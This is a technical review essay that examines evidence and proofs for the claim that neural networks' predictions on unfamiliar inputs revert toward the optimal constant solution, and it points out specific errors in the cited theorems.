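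Looking only at a classifier's mistakes can lower its average confidence even when the distribution of inputs hasn't changed. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier with two labels gives 95 percent confidence to 80 percent of its inputs and 60 percent confidence to the rest. Its average confidence is 88 percent. It gets 4 percent of all inputs wrong in the confident group and 8 percent in the unsure group, so two thirds of its mistakes come from the unsure group. Average confidence among the mistakes is therefore only 72 percent, which is 16 points lower than the average over all inputs.

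It would be fairer to compare misclassified reviews by unfamiliar users with misclassified reviews by familiar ones. Selecting reviews by misclassification may also violate the condition on label shares, since a classifier that favors common ratings will make more of its mistakes on rare ones. It also removes the independence that made the image score attractive, because which reviews count as unfamiliar now depends on the network's own errors.

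DistilBERT is also the only transformer in the study, so the claim that reversion occurs in transformers as well as convolutional networks is based on this one dataset. DistilBERT is also a very small language model by 2026 standards.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides some indirect support. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), so it is a classifier with one class for each token in its vocabulary. Its OCS under cross-entropy is the frequency of each token in the training text. In Pythia 410M, a model with 410 million parameters, Stolfo and colleagues found that less confident predictions tended to be closer to those frequencies. They describe the token frequencies as the distribution the model defaults to when it is very uncertain.

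Token frequencies are extremely uneven, so the default they describe is very different from a uniform one. But the correlation doesn't show which of the two the predictions approach. Stolfo and colleagues measured the divergence from the token frequencies to the prediction, and on that measure almost any flat distribution looks close compared with a sharply peaked one. In the example with shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent, a prediction of 99 percent for the first class has a divergence of 1.62, while the uniform prediction has a divergence of only 0.07. They also compared confident with unconfident predictions, not familiar with unfamiliar text, and even an ordinary sentence can have many plausible next words.

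### Regression

The two regression datasets matter because the models trained on them have no softmax. Kang and colleagues blurred the UTKFace portraits by increasing amounts, and the predictions moved closer to the OCS. Impulse noise on the same portraits moved the predictions away from the OCS, so the result is about blur in particular.

The task in SkinLesionPixels is to estimate how many pixels of a small picture a skin lesion covers. The dataset has a natural shift, since the 6,592 training images come from Austria and the 2,259 test images from Australia. Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023) created it and used it as one of eight regression benchmarks in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*

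Gustafsson and colleagues tested five methods that give each estimate a 90 percent interval, including a ResNet34 with the Gaussian loss, the combination Kang and colleagues used. They first adjusted every method so its intervals contained exactly 90 percent of the true values on held-out Austrian images. On the Australian images, the best method's intervals contained only about 82 percent. None of the five methods reached 90 percent on any of the six real-world datasets.

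This shortfall in coverage suggests that the Gaussian network's predictions stopped well short of the OCS. If they had reverted completely, each image would have received about the same wide interval, based on the spread of all the training labels. That interval would contain roughly 90 percent of the Australian values if lesion sizes there resembled those in Austria. Alternatively, lesion sizes may have differed between the countries, but then the label mixes do not match and the distances that Kang and colleagues measured are hard to compare.

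Predictions can move partway toward the OCS and remain overconfident. If the typical error triples on unfamiliar images while the predicted standard deviation only doubles, the predictions are less confident but their intervals are still too narrow.

When the labels shift, even complete reversion gives poor intervals. In one of Gustafsson and colleagues' synthetic tasks, a model counts the cells in an image. Training images contain 50 to 150 cells, and test images contain 1 to 200. If the counts are evenly spread, the OCS has a mean of 100 and a 90 percent interval from about 52 to 148, which contains fewer than half of the test counts. In their experiment, the intervals from an ensemble of five Gaussian networks covered about 59 percent of the test counts.

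Rocha and colleagues point out another danger of constant predictions in regression, which is that a plausible value in the middle of the range raises less suspicion than one far outside it. For example, an age estimate of 40 for an unreadable photograph looks unremarkable. Someone who sees only the predicted mean, without a standard deviation, can't tell that the network has fallen back on a default.

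### Replications

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication of the eight-dataset study on images, text or regression. Rocha and colleagues accept its finding as a counterexample to the view that networks diverge far from their training data, but they did not repeat the measurements. Rubruck and colleagues' experiments on the OCS concern early training, so they are not a replication either.

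Two studies of other architectures are relevant to whether outputs converge at all. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) examined a transformer that receives examples of ten-dimensional inputs with their values and predicts the value at a new point. For each of 20 functions, the researchers gave the transformer 40 examples and then moved the new point outward along every axis in both directions. The predictions varied considerably near the training range and settled to finite values far outside it.

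In a separate test, the normalized error rose from 0.23 on familiar inputs to 0.77 when the scale of the inputs tripled. With larger shifts, it stayed near the error of always predicting zero. Either predictions that collapse to zero or predictions that vary but are wrong would produce such an error. Neither result shows that the limiting values equal the optimal constant solution.

*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) gives a theoretical result for tabular foundation models, which are transformers that take a table of labelled rows and a new row, and predict the new row's label without further training. The attention mechanism sets how much weight each labelled row gets. If a new row is so remote that all the labelled rows get about equal weight, the network effectively works from their average, and the paper proves that every such row gets the same prediction. Accuracy on these rows is then the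 share whose true label matches the top class of that constant prediction. The proof assumes this idealized behaviour of attention, and it shows that predictions converge to a constant but not that the constant is the label marginal.

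## Why the features shrink: lost overlap with the weights

Kang and colleagues argue that the signal from an unfamiliar input shrinks because it overlaps less with the directions that the weights amplify. They support this explanation with measurements on trained image networks and a theorem about simplified ones. The measurements fit the explanation but don't show how much of the shrinkage it accounts for. The theorem's proof has a flaw in its final step, and the printed bound is weaker than one that holds for every input, familiar or not.

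### The signal layer by layer

The signal at layer $i$ is $W_i\phi_i(x)$, the product of the layer's weights and its incoming features. Kang and colleagues tracked its size with the ratio

$$r_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}\,\lVert W_i\phi_i(x)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\,\lVert W_i\phi_i(x)\rVert^2},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over inputs. A ratio of 1 means that the signal is as strong for unfamiliar inputs as for familiar ones. Because the ratio compares squared lengths, a value of 0.25 corresponds to a signal of about half the usual length.

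Kang and colleagues computed the ratio at five depths in a four-layer MNIST network and at six in a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10. In the later layers, the ratio fell steadily as they rotated the digits further or added more noise to the photographs, and the drop was larger in deeper layers.

The networks received inputs of roughly normal strength or greater and then weakened them. Rotating a digit hardly changes the length of its pixel vector, and independent noise makes the vector longer on average, so faint inputs can't explain the small feature norms.

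The ratio is different from the last-layer feature norm $\lVert h\rVert$, which most of the detection literature measures. A feature with a large norm contributes no signal if it is orthogonal to the output weights. The biases can also keep the norm large after the signal entering the last hidden layer is lost. If that signal drops to zero, a ReLU layer still outputs $\max(0, b)$, which has norm 4 for 64 units with a bias of 0.5 each. The norm can therefore fall only modestly even when almost all of the signal is lost.

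### Overlap with the strongest directions

A weight matrix doesn't treat all directions alike. For any matrix, one can find a set of perpendicular input directions that it maps to perpendicular output directions, multiplying each by its own factor. These factors are the singular values, and the input directions with the largest factors are the top singular directions. Low-rank weights have a few large singular values and nearly cancel every other direction. (Strictly, the rank of a matrix is the number of singular values that aren't zero. Trained matrices rarely have exact zeros, so "low-rank" here means approximately so.)

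Let $c_k$ be the share of a feature's squared length, or energy, that lies along the $k$-th direction, and let $s_k$ be the singular value for that direction. The shares add up to 1, and

$$\lVert W\phi\rVert^2 = \lVert\phi\rVert^2 \sum_k s_k^2\, c_k.$$

For example, a matrix might have two singular values of 3 and the rest at 0.1, with input features of length 1. If a familiar input has 95 percent of its energy in the top two directions, its squared output length is $0.95 \times 9 + 0.05 \times 0.01$, or about 8.6. If an unfamiliar input has 30 percent there, its squared output length is about 2.7. The ratio $r$ is 0.32, even though both features started with the same length. A feature pointing in a random direction in a 100-dimensional space has on average 2 percent of its energy in the top two directions, which gives a squared output length of about 0.19.

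Kang and colleagues measured this overlap as

$$\frac{\lVert V_{\text{top}}^\top \phi_j(x)\rVert^2}{\lVert\phi_j(x)\rVert^2},$$

where the columns of $V_{\text{top}}$ are the top singular directions of $W_j$. Stretching the feature leaves this share unchanged, so it isolates the feature's direction. The share fell as the rotation or noise increased, and they conclude that this loss of overlap is why the signal shrinks.

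The evidence for why the features shrink is weaker than the evidence that they shrink. The overlap measurements cover only one layer in each network, while the ratio $r_i$ spans the whole network. The formula above also allows two causes of a small signal, since $\phi$ can have a small norm or overlap little with the top directions of $W$. Both are likely in later layers, because the features there come from a signal that earlier layers have already weakened. Comparing $\lVert W\phi\rVert^2 / \lVert\phi\rVert^2$ for familiar and unfamiliar inputs at every layer would separate the two causes and avoid having to decide how many directions count as "top".

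### Larger networks and normalization

The same trends appeared in a ResNet50 that Kang and colleagues trained on ImageNet and tested on sketches and artistic renditions of the same classes. This network is much larger than the other two, and the sketches aren't degraded photographs, so the shrinkage isn't limited to smaller networks or to noise.

Kang and colleagues also tested whether normalization layers, which rescale activations inside a network to keep training stable, remove the effect. They used the small MNIST network and AlexNet, an older convolutional network, and trained three versions of each, one without normalization, one with batch normalization and one with layer normalization, keeping everything else fixed. The trends were similar in all versions.

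This is expected with batch normalization, which at test time normally shifts and rescales each unit by values stored during training. Every input gets the same adjustment, so a weak signal stays weak. Layer normalization uses the average and spread of each input's own activations, which brings every input to roughly the same overall size. A signal that had only become fainter would return to about normal strength at the next such layer. If $W\phi$ is still small further on, the direction of the features is the more likely cause. Of all the measurements, this one supports the overlap explanation most, although it comes from two small networks. Kang and colleagues measured the internals of image networks only, so their results don't show whether the signal also shrinks in DistilBERT.

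### Why training might produce low-rank weights

The overlap explanation holds only if the weights have a few strong directions. Kang and colleagues derive this property from a theory of how gradient descent behaves when training continues after the network already classifies every training example correctly.

The theory uses a simplified, fully connected network with ReLU activations, no biases, and a single number $f(x)$ as output. The sign of $f(x)$ determines which of two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, the network predicts. All inputs have length at most 1, and the loss on an example is $e^{-y f(x)}$. Training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

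The quantity $y f(x)$ is positive when the network classifies $x$ correctly, and its smallest value over the training set is the margin. Once the margin is positive, doubling every weight in a network with $L$ layers multiplies all outputs by $2^L$ and lowers the loss further, so training never reaches a best set of weights. The weights grow without limit, but their proportions converge.

Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, restate the theorem that describes where they settle. Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li proved most of it, and Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky removed an assumption. If gradient flow reaches a point where the network classifies all the training data correctly, the direction of the weights converges to a KKT point of the problem

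$$\min_\theta \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f(x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for every } i,$$

where $\theta$ collects all the weights. The problem asks for the smallest weights that achieve a margin of 1. A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for a solution. Like a flat spot on a curve, it may or may not be the minimum.

*Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks* (Timor, Vardi and Shamir, 2022) links small weights to low rank. The argument compares a matrix's spectral norm, which is its largest singular value, with its Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared singular values. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, and for a nonzero matrix the two are equal only when the rank is one.

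In their simplest case, the numerical targets are all zero or positive, and the network must fit them exactly. Suppose a 3-layer network fits the data and each layer has a Frobenius norm of at most 3. Scaling down the weights in these layers and adding 97 single-neuron layers, which amplify the signal back to its original size, gives a 100-layer network that computes the same function. Because the amplification is spread over so many layers, no layer needs a Frobenius norm above $3^{3/100}$, or about 1.03.

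The network with the smallest possible weights has weights no larger than this construction's, and Timor and colleagues show that its layers must all have the same Frobenius norm. So each of its layers also has a Frobenius norm of at most 1.03. At least one input of length 1 or less must produce an output of 1 or more, so the product of the layers' spectral norms is at least 1, and so is their average. The two norms must therefore be nearly equal in the typical layer, which means that layer is close to rank one.

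If the shallow network has $k$ layers with Frobenius norms of at most $B$, the ratio of spectral to Frobenius norm in the optimal network with $L$ layers averages at least $B^{-k/L}$, which approaches 1 as $L$ grows. This bound doesn't depend on the width of the layers.

The tendency toward low rank depends on depth. Timor and colleagues also proved that shallow networks can avoid low rank. They considered a network with two layers of two neurons each, two outputs and a squared-error loss, which had to fit two training points more than 90 degrees apart. A solution with a rank-one first layer always exists, but gradient flow from a small enough starting point never converges to one. In an experiment with training points just over 90 degrees apart, 79 of 288 runs reached a negligible loss. All 79 ended with rank-two matrices that were not close to rank one.

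### What Proposition 4.1 proves about familiar inputs

Kang and colleagues state one result for familiar inputs and one for unfamiliar inputs. The first, Proposition 4.1, is a lower bound on the length of familiar features. Suppose each of the $L$ layers has a spectral norm of at most $C_0^{1/L}$, so the product over all layers is at most $C_0$, and the network achieves a margin of $\gamma$ on its training data. Then for new inputs from the training distribution, the average length of the features at any layer is at least about $\gamma/C_0$, minus terms that vanish as the training set grows.

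The proof runs backward from the output. A ReLU never lengthens a vector, and the layers after layer $j$ can stretch a feature by at most the product of their spectral norms. To produce an output of size $\gamma$, the feature must therefore have been at least $\gamma/C_0$ long. A standard generalization bound then extends the margin from the training examples to most new examples from the same distribution. (The printed proof has the inequality in this bound the wrong way round. The bound it needs limits how often new examples fall short of the margin.)

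This result is sound in outline, but the lower bound it gives is weak. In the example with three shallow layers of norm 3, the product of the spectral norms can be as high as 27, so a margin of 1 guarantees an average length of only about 0.04. Familiarity also enters the argument only through the size of the output, since any input that produces a large output must have features at least that long. Showing that unfamiliar features are shorter requires an upper bound on their length.

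### Theorem 4.1 and the missing "−1"

Theorem 4.1 is meant to supply that upper bound. It says that each layer of the trained network has a single direction that matters. If the features of unfamiliar inputs have an average component of at most $\epsilon$ along that direction, at any one layer, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}\,|f(x)| \;\lesssim\; C_0\left(\epsilon + C_2^{-1/L}\sqrt{\tfrac{L+1}{L}}\right),$$

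where $C_2$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the depth $L$.

The idea of the proof is to split a layer's matrix into its strongest direction and a remainder. With $\sigma$ as the largest singular value, $v$ as the matching input direction, $u$ as the output direction and $R$ as the remainder, $W = \sigma u v^\top + R$. For an incoming feature $h$,

$$\lVert Wh\rVert \;\le\; \sigma\,|v^\top h| + \lVert R\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert .$$

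If $h$ has little overlap with the direction $v$, the first term is small. If $W$ is also close to rank one, the second term is small too. The later layers can increase the size of the result only by a limited factor, so the output must be small.

The size of the remainder follows from the two norms. Let $q = \lVert W\rVert_F/\sigma$ be the ratio of Frobenius to spectral norm. The squared singular values add up to $q^2\sigma^2$, and the strongest direction accounts for $\sigma^2$ of that, so

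$$\lVert R\rVert_F = \sigma\sqrt{q^2 - 1}.$$

A rank-one matrix has $q = 1$ and no remainder. Kang and colleagues include the "−1" in this expression, then replace $\sqrt{q^2-1}$ with $q$ in the next inequality. The step is valid because $q$ is larger, but it replaces a quantity that can shrink to zero with one that is never below 1.

The second term in the theorem is an upper bound on $q$, so it is at least 1, and the whole printed bound is at least $C_0(\epsilon + 1)$. But for any input of length at most 1, the output can't exceed the product of the spectral norms, which is at most $C_0$. The theorem as printed therefore adds nothing to this simpler bound, even when $\epsilon$ is zero. The simpler bound also holds for training inputs and needs no condition on the features.

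Keeping the "−1" gives a bound with content. Write $\rho = \sqrt{q^2-1}$ for the relative size of the remainder at the layer in question. Earlier layers can have stretched the input by at most the product of their spectral norms, and later layers can stretch $Wh$ by at most the product of theirs. Since $C_0$ is at least 1 in this setting, combining these with the inequality for $\lVert Wh\rVert$ yields

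$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}\,|f(x)| \;\le\; C_0(\epsilon + \rho).$$

The same argument gives a limit on the length of the features at every later layer. That length is closer to what Kang and colleagues measured than the output is.

Everything now depends on how $\rho$ behaves with depth. If the theorem's expression for $q$ were right, then for large $L$

$$\rho^2 \;\le\; C_2^{-2/L}\,\frac{L+1}{L} - 1 \;\approx\; \frac{1 - 2\ln C_2}{L},$$

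and the remainder would vanish like one over the square root of the depth. For two classes, though, that expression is wrong.

### Why two classes need more than one direction

Timor and colleagues prove a separate, weaker bound for two classes. In deep networks, the average ratio of spectral to Frobenius norm is at least roughly $1/\sqrt{2}$, compared with 1 in the theorem for non-negative targets. In terms of $q$, the limit is $\sqrt 2$.

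Kang and colleagues re-derive this bound correctly but then absorb the factor $\sqrt 2$ into a constant that they raise to the power $1/L$. At $L = 100$, this turns the factor into about 1.003, when it should be 1.41 at any depth. With the factor restored, $\rho$ tends to 1 for two classes, and the bound on the output tends to $C_0(\epsilon + 1)$ again.

The table gives the resulting limits on $\rho$ for the earlier example, a 3-layer network with Frobenius norms of at most 3. These limits depend on the temporary assumption that the average over layers holds at each layer.

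| Depth of the trained network | Limit on ρ, non-negative targets | Limit on ρ, two classes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.97 | 1.57 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 1.01 |

The factor of $\sqrt 2$ arises because Timor and colleagues carry the signal through the added layers with two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative values. A layer that copies both neurons has two singular values of 1, so its Frobenius norm is $\sqrt 2$. Two neurons are needed because, without biases, multiplying a feature by a positive number multiplies the final output by the same number. If the features of all training examples lay along one ray from the origin, their outputs would all have the same sign, and the network couldn't separate the classes.

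A rank-one matrix can also work, by sending positive signals to one neuron and negative signals to another. But each ReLU then discards part of the signal, and compensating requires a squared Frobenius norm of 4 per layer. Between these two designs, minimizing the weight norm favors the one with two equal singular values. An unfamiliar feature could then have no overlap with one of the two directions and still pass through the other at full strength.

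The result that the remainder vanishes thus applies to a different problem, fitting non-negative targets exactly with the smallest possible weights. Timor and colleagues note that gradient flow on squared error isn't known to find the smallest weights by itself, although an explicit penalty on the weights pushes toward them.

Even there, the bound becomes useful only for extremely deep networks. In the example, $C_0$ can be 27, so the bound on unfamiliar outputs drops below 1 only when $\rho$ is under 1/27. With $\epsilon = 0$, that requires about 4,800 layers.

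### From the average layer to every layer

Timor and colleagues bound an average over layers, but Kang and colleagues apply the bound to each layer. If 98 of 100 layers have a ratio of 1 and the other two have a ratio of 0.5, the average is still 0.99, but each of those two layers could have four equally strong directions. The claim that features need only miss one direction "at any layer" then fails at those two. Restricting the theorem to most layers would fix this, since missing the strong direction at a single low-rank layer already makes the output small.

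*Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features* (Jacot, 2023) proves a result of that form that also allows several strong directions. It applies to deep networks that have biases and whose squared weights sum to at most $kL + c$, where $L$ is the number of layers, $c$ is fixed, and $k$ is the number of independent directions in which the output responds to small changes in the input. In such a network, each weight matrix can be paired with a matrix that has exactly $k$ singular values of 1 and the rest 0, so that the squared distances between the pairs sum to at most a constant. Because that sum is spread over $L$ layers, most layers have $k$ singular values close to 1, and the rest are at most of order $1/\sqrt L$.

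The biases also remove the difficulty with two classes. A network can add a constant to its signal to keep it positive, carry it through the middle layers with one neuron, and subtract the constant at the end. This takes a squared norm of about 1 per layer, so $k = 1$ is possible. The remainder then vanishes with depth in most layers, provided training gets within a fixed amount of the smallest possible weights.

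Jacot observed this structure in a network with 25 layers of 200 neurons, trained with a penalty on the weights. The task depended on only two numbers, and two singular values stood out in the middle layers. The first few layers compress the input to a small number of dimensions, and the last few expand it again to produce the output. In a related experiment, however, networks with more than 25 layers failed to train and ended with all their weights at zero.

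### Does training find the smallest weights?

Timor and colleagues' theorem for two classes and Kang and colleagues' adaptation both assume that gradient flow reaches the global optimum, the solution with the smallest weights. Kang and colleagues state this assumption in a lemma in the appendix but not in the theorem. They justify it by noting that a global optimum must satisfy the KKT conditions. But the proof needs the converse, that a point satisfying the KKT conditions is a global optimum, and this is not always true for ReLU networks.

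Vardi and colleagues give a counterexample with two training points, $(1, \tfrac14)$ and $(-1, \tfrac14)$, both labelled 1, and a network with two hidden neurons. At the start, the first neuron is active on both points and the second on neither. A ReLU neuron that is inactive on all the data receives no gradient, so the second neuron never changes and the first must fit both points alone. After rescaling to a margin of 1, the squared weights add up to 8, compared with about 3.9 for a network in which each neuron is active on a different point. The solution that gradient flow finds isn't a local optimum, because using the second neuron slightly would reduce this sum. The usual random initialization produces such a starting point with a fixed positive probability.

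This invalidates the proof but doesn't settle whether the weights have low rank. In the counterexample, the worse solution uses only one neuron, so its first layer has rank one, while the smaller weights have rank two. So training can miss the optimum and still produce low-rank weights, for a reason the theorem doesn't cover. For fully connected networks without ReLUs, Vardi and colleagues prove that gradient flow reaches the global optimum at any depth, and every layer has rank one at that optimum.

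### Relative and absolute size

The weights keep growing during training, so the bounds apply to a copy of the network rescaled to a margin of 1, meaning that every training example has an output of at least 1. The bounds therefore limit the output for unfamiliar inputs only relative to the output for familiar ones. Suppose an unfamiliar input has an output of 0.1 in the rescaled copy. If training continues until the smallest training output is 100, the unfamiliar output grows to 10, which as a logit means a confidence of more than 99.99 percent. Relative shrinkage alone can't guarantee that predictions approach a constant, although in practice training stops long before the weights become infinite.

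The restriction to inputs of length at most 1 also matters because, in a bias-free ReLU network, multiplying all pixels by ten multiplies the output by ten. Hein and colleagues' proof shows that confidence becomes arbitrarily high far from the data, but the theorem doesn't conflict with it because the theorem excludes inputs that far away.

### Whether unfamiliar inputs miss the strong directions

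Even a fully repaired theorem would show only that if features miss the strong directions, the outputs are small. Kang and colleagues hypothesize that the features of real unfamiliar inputs do miss these directions, because training adapts the weights to familiar inputs and nothing in it pushes unfamiliar inputs toward the same directions.

In a layer of 200 neurons with two strong directions, a randomly chosen direction has on average only 1 percent of its energy in those two, which supports the lost-overlap explanation. But the features of a sketch or a rotated digit aren't random, because they come from the same early layers as the features of familiar images, and a sketched cat shares many outlines with a photographed one. The remaining overlap has to be measured, and it presumably varies with the kind of shift. Adversarial images, for instance, are an exception to the reversion pattern.

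The measured overlap also drops only part of the way to zero, while the theorem is informative only when the overlap is nearly zero. If 30 percent of a feature's energy is in the strong directions, its component in those directions is still more than half as long as the whole feature.

Low rank alone also does not predict the gradual decline that Kang and colleagues observed. In the earlier example with singular values of 3 and 0.1, the unfamiliar feature leaves the layer with 99.7 percent of its remaining energy in the two strong output directions. If the next layer is linear and its strong input directions match these, the unfamiliar feature now aligns with them almost as well as a familiar one does, and $r$ stays at 0.32 however many such layers follow. When the strong directions amplify only twice as much as the weak ones, $r$ falls more gradually, to 0.49, 0.36 and 0.33 after one, two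 and three layers, but it still levels off near 0.32.

Jacot's results suggest the same thing. Under some further conditions, the features in most layers have about $k$ dimensions for any dataset, whether or not the network trained on it. An unfamiliar input would then lose most of its signal when it enters the low-dimensional layers. The signal would keep shrinking in later layers only if something kept turning the features away from the strong directions. The ReLUs could do this, since they switch off different neurons for different inputs, but none of these theorems shows that they do.

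The networks in the experiments differ from those in the theorems in other ways too. They separate ten or more classes, so they need more strong directions than a two-class network does. The ResNets also have skip connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its output. Features can bypass the block's weight matrices through these connections, so even exactly low-rank matrices might not remove the signal. The networks in Theorem 4.1 have no biases, so the constant they approach is always zero. Kang and colleagues treat the constant separately, in a proposition about a network with a single output bias.

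## Why the leftover constants resemble the best constant prediction

Small features lead to the optimal constant solution only if training has stored that solution in the network's biases. A low training loss does not guarantee this, and it is hard to check on the usual image benchmarks because their classes are about equally common.

### Setting the signal to zero

Kang and colleagues measured the leftover output directly. They wrote the network as

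$$f(x) = g_{k+1}\big(\sigma(W_k\phi_k(x) + b_k)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the nonlinearity at layer $k$ and $g_{k+1}$ stands for all the layers after it. Replacing the signal $W_k\phi_k(x)$ with zero leaves $g_{k+1}(\sigma(b_k))$, which is the same for every input. This output is the network's accumulated constants. It combines the biases of layer $k$ with those of every later layer.

At one of the last layers, the accumulated constants closely matched the optimal constant solution (OCS) on MNIST and CIFAR-10, both for classifiers trained with cross-entropy and for reward predictors trained with squared error. The results were similar for the ResNet50 trained on ImageNet and for the small networks with and without normalization. Kang and colleagues show the match in plots but don't report numerical distances between the constants and the OCS.

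The biases could have come out differently. With squared error and a linear output layer, the best output bias $b$ is the one that makes the average prediction equal to the average label, so

$$b = \bar y - W\bar h,$$

where $\bar h$ is the average training feature. The output bias equals the OCS only if the average feature contributes no signal. Take the three people aged 20, 30 and 70 again. One network could fit them with a bias of 40 and signals of −20, −10 and 30. Another could use a bias of 25 and signals of −5, 5 and 45. Both predict every age perfectly, but if the features vanish, one outputs 40 and the other 25.

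Biases in earlier layers can make up the difference. Suppose the network with the bias of 25 has a hidden unit that outputs 1 for every training photograph and adds 15 years to the prediction. If the unit's bias produces that 1, the unit still outputs 1 when the signal entering its layer drops to zero, and the network outputs 40. If the 1 comes from something all the training photographs share, such as a bright background, the unit outputs 0 without the signal and the network outputs 25. The accumulated constants are therefore a better measure than the output bias alone, but they can depend on the layer where one removes the signal.

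### Equal classes hide the difference

On roughly balanced data such as MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a classifier's optimal constant solution (OCS) is close to the uniform output that zero logits give. Biases usually start at zero, so a classifier's outputs on unfamiliar inputs would approach the OCS even if its biases encoded nothing about the labels.

Mildly unequal classes don't help much in telling a uniform default from the OCS. With label shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent, the divergence between the uniform prediction and the OCS is about 0.07 nats (units based on natural logarithms) in either direction. A prediction of 99 percent for the first class and half a percent for each of the others is 0.64 nats from the OCS. A network that moved from that prediction to the uniform one would seem to have moved about nine tenths of the way to the OCS, even if its real default was uniform. The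 gap is larger when the classes are more unequal. For two classes, the uniform prediction is 0.51 nats from the OCS with shares of 90 and 10 percent, and 1.61 nats with shares of 99 and 1 percent.

The reward predictors provide better evidence. If all their biases were zero, their accumulated constants would be zero for every action, but they were close to −3.5 for each class and 0 for abstaining. Training must therefore have put information about the rewards into the constants.

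The biases reflect only the general level of the rewards here, because all ten classes have about the same average reward. For a class with a share $q$ of the labels, the average reward for naming it is $5q - 4$. If the classes had shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent, the leftover constants would have to be −1.5, −2.5 and −3 to match the best constant prediction. Such data would test whether the biases also encode how common each class is. Nobody seems to have published a test that removes the signal from a network trained on strongly unequal classes.

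### What the margin points determine

Kang and colleagues also analyze the bias mathematically, in a network with only one. They take the bias-free, two-class networks of Theorem 4.1, add a single constant $b$ to the output, and train with the exponential loss $e^{-y(f(x)+b)}$. The margin points are the training examples with the smallest value of $y f(x)$, which are the ones the network comes closest to getting wrong. Proposition 4.2 states that if gradient flow converges in direction, the learned bias satisfies

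$$\hat b \;\propto \sum_{k \,\in\, \text{margin points}} y_k .$$

The margin points matter because each example contributes to the bias's gradient in proportion to its loss. As the weights grow, the losses of the margin points become far larger than all the others. Suppose $yf(x)$ is 1 for one example and 1.2 for another. Once the outputs have grown a hundredfold, these values are 100 and 120, and the first example's loss is $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million, times the second's.

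The bias given by the proposition can differ from the OCS when the classes are imbalanced. For a training set with 900 positive and 100 negative examples, the OCS minimizes $0.9\,e^{-b} + 0.1\,e^{b}$, so $e^{2b} = 9$ and the OCS is $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 9 \approx 1.10$. Its average loss is 0.6, compared with 1 for a bias of zero. But if 20 positive and 20 negative examples are margin points, their labels add up to zero, so the proposition gives a bias of zero, which is the best constant only when the classes are evenly split.

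Such a case is easy to construct because margin points lie near the boundary between the classes, and their number on each side need not reflect the class sizes. Adding positive examples far from the boundary raises the OCS without changing the margin points. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the bias approximates the OCS only if the margin points have about the same label mix as the whole training set, which here would mean nine positive margin points for every negative one.

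Even with the right mix, their proof establishes only whether the bias is positive or negative, because it derives only the direction in which the bias moves and the bias is a single number. In the proof, the bias also grows without limit, so a positive bias would eventually pass 1.10.

A further problem is that the proof treats the losses at all margin points as equal. If $yf(x) = m$ at every margin point, a positive one has a loss of $e^{-(m+b)}$ and a negative one $e^{-(m-b)}$, and these are equal only when $b$ is zero. Keeping the two apart leads to a more useful result. Hold the other weights fixed, and let there be $n_+$ positive and $n_-$ negative margin points. If their losses dominate, the best bias satisfies $n_+ e^{-b} = n_- e^{b}$, so

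$$b = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{n_+}{n_-}.$$

With the other weights fixed, the best bias is the OCS of the margin points alone. It is 1.10 for 18 positive and 2 negative margin points, and zero for 20 of each. If $yf(x)$ were the same for every training example, all of them would be margin points, and the best bias would be the OCS of the training set. In real training the other weights also change, so this calculation suggests why a bias might end up near the OCS without proving that it will.

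### Networks learn the OCS first

The start of training gives another reason to expect the OCS in the biases. Rubruck and colleagues analyzed linear networks, which have no nonlinearity between layers, trained with squared error from small initial weights. The outputs start near zero, so the error on each example is roughly its label. The gradient for the output bias is the average error, which at that point is roughly the mean label, so the bias moves directly toward the OCS. In a two-layer network, the weights learn more slowly at first because each layer's small weights scale down the other layer's gradient.

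Biases in the first layer have a similar effect, although they also start slowly. Such a bias is equivalent to an extra input that always equals 1. A two-layer linear network learns the correlations between inputs and labels one pattern at a time, starting with the strongest. The formula for the growth of a pattern of strength $s$ (a singular value of the input–label correlation matrix) contains the factor $e^{-2st/\tau}$, where $t$ is time and $\tau$ is a constant set by the learning rate and the size of the dataset. A pattern twice as strong therefore takes about half as long to learn.

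Rubruck and colleagues prove that the strongest pattern is the one linking the average input to the average label, so the network learns the OCS first. The proof requires that, among both the inputs and the labels, all similarities between examples are positive and every example has the same total similarity to the rest of the dataset. Their artificial task satisfies these conditions, while natural images do so only approximately.

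Convolutional networks went through the same early phase in experiments, including on data with unequal labels. One training set contained two digits, one twice as common as the other, and another was CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits with 40 attributes to predict, some much more common than others. On both, the outputs moved toward the actual label frequencies early in training, with squared error and with a form of cross-entropy. For the two digits, an even split is only 0.06 nats from the OCS, yet the cross-entropy networks still moved closer to it. The early default therefore reflects how common the labels are rather than a uniform guess.

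People showed a similar tendency. Ten participants spent three days learning which three plants went with each of eight planets. Some plants went with several planets, and early on the participants chose the most common plants too often, as the networks with biases did. A second group of 46 people, recruited online, did the same. This phase isn't necessary for learning the task, since linear networks without biases learned it without going through the phase. Rubruck and colleagues could not determine whether the tendency has the same cause in people as in networks.

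### Where the early solution ends up

These results make it plausible that the final biases lie near the OCS. The biases can get there early, and later training mainly has to add whatever distinguishes one input from another. But nothing keeps them there. The networks' outputs left the OCS as training continued, and *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) gives a general theory of such transitions. In this theory, training moves between saddle points, where the loss is flat but not at a minimum, and the solutions become more complex. In the squared-error case, the relation $b = \bar y - W\bar h$ also means that the output bias moves away from the mean label if the average feature comes to contribute a signal.

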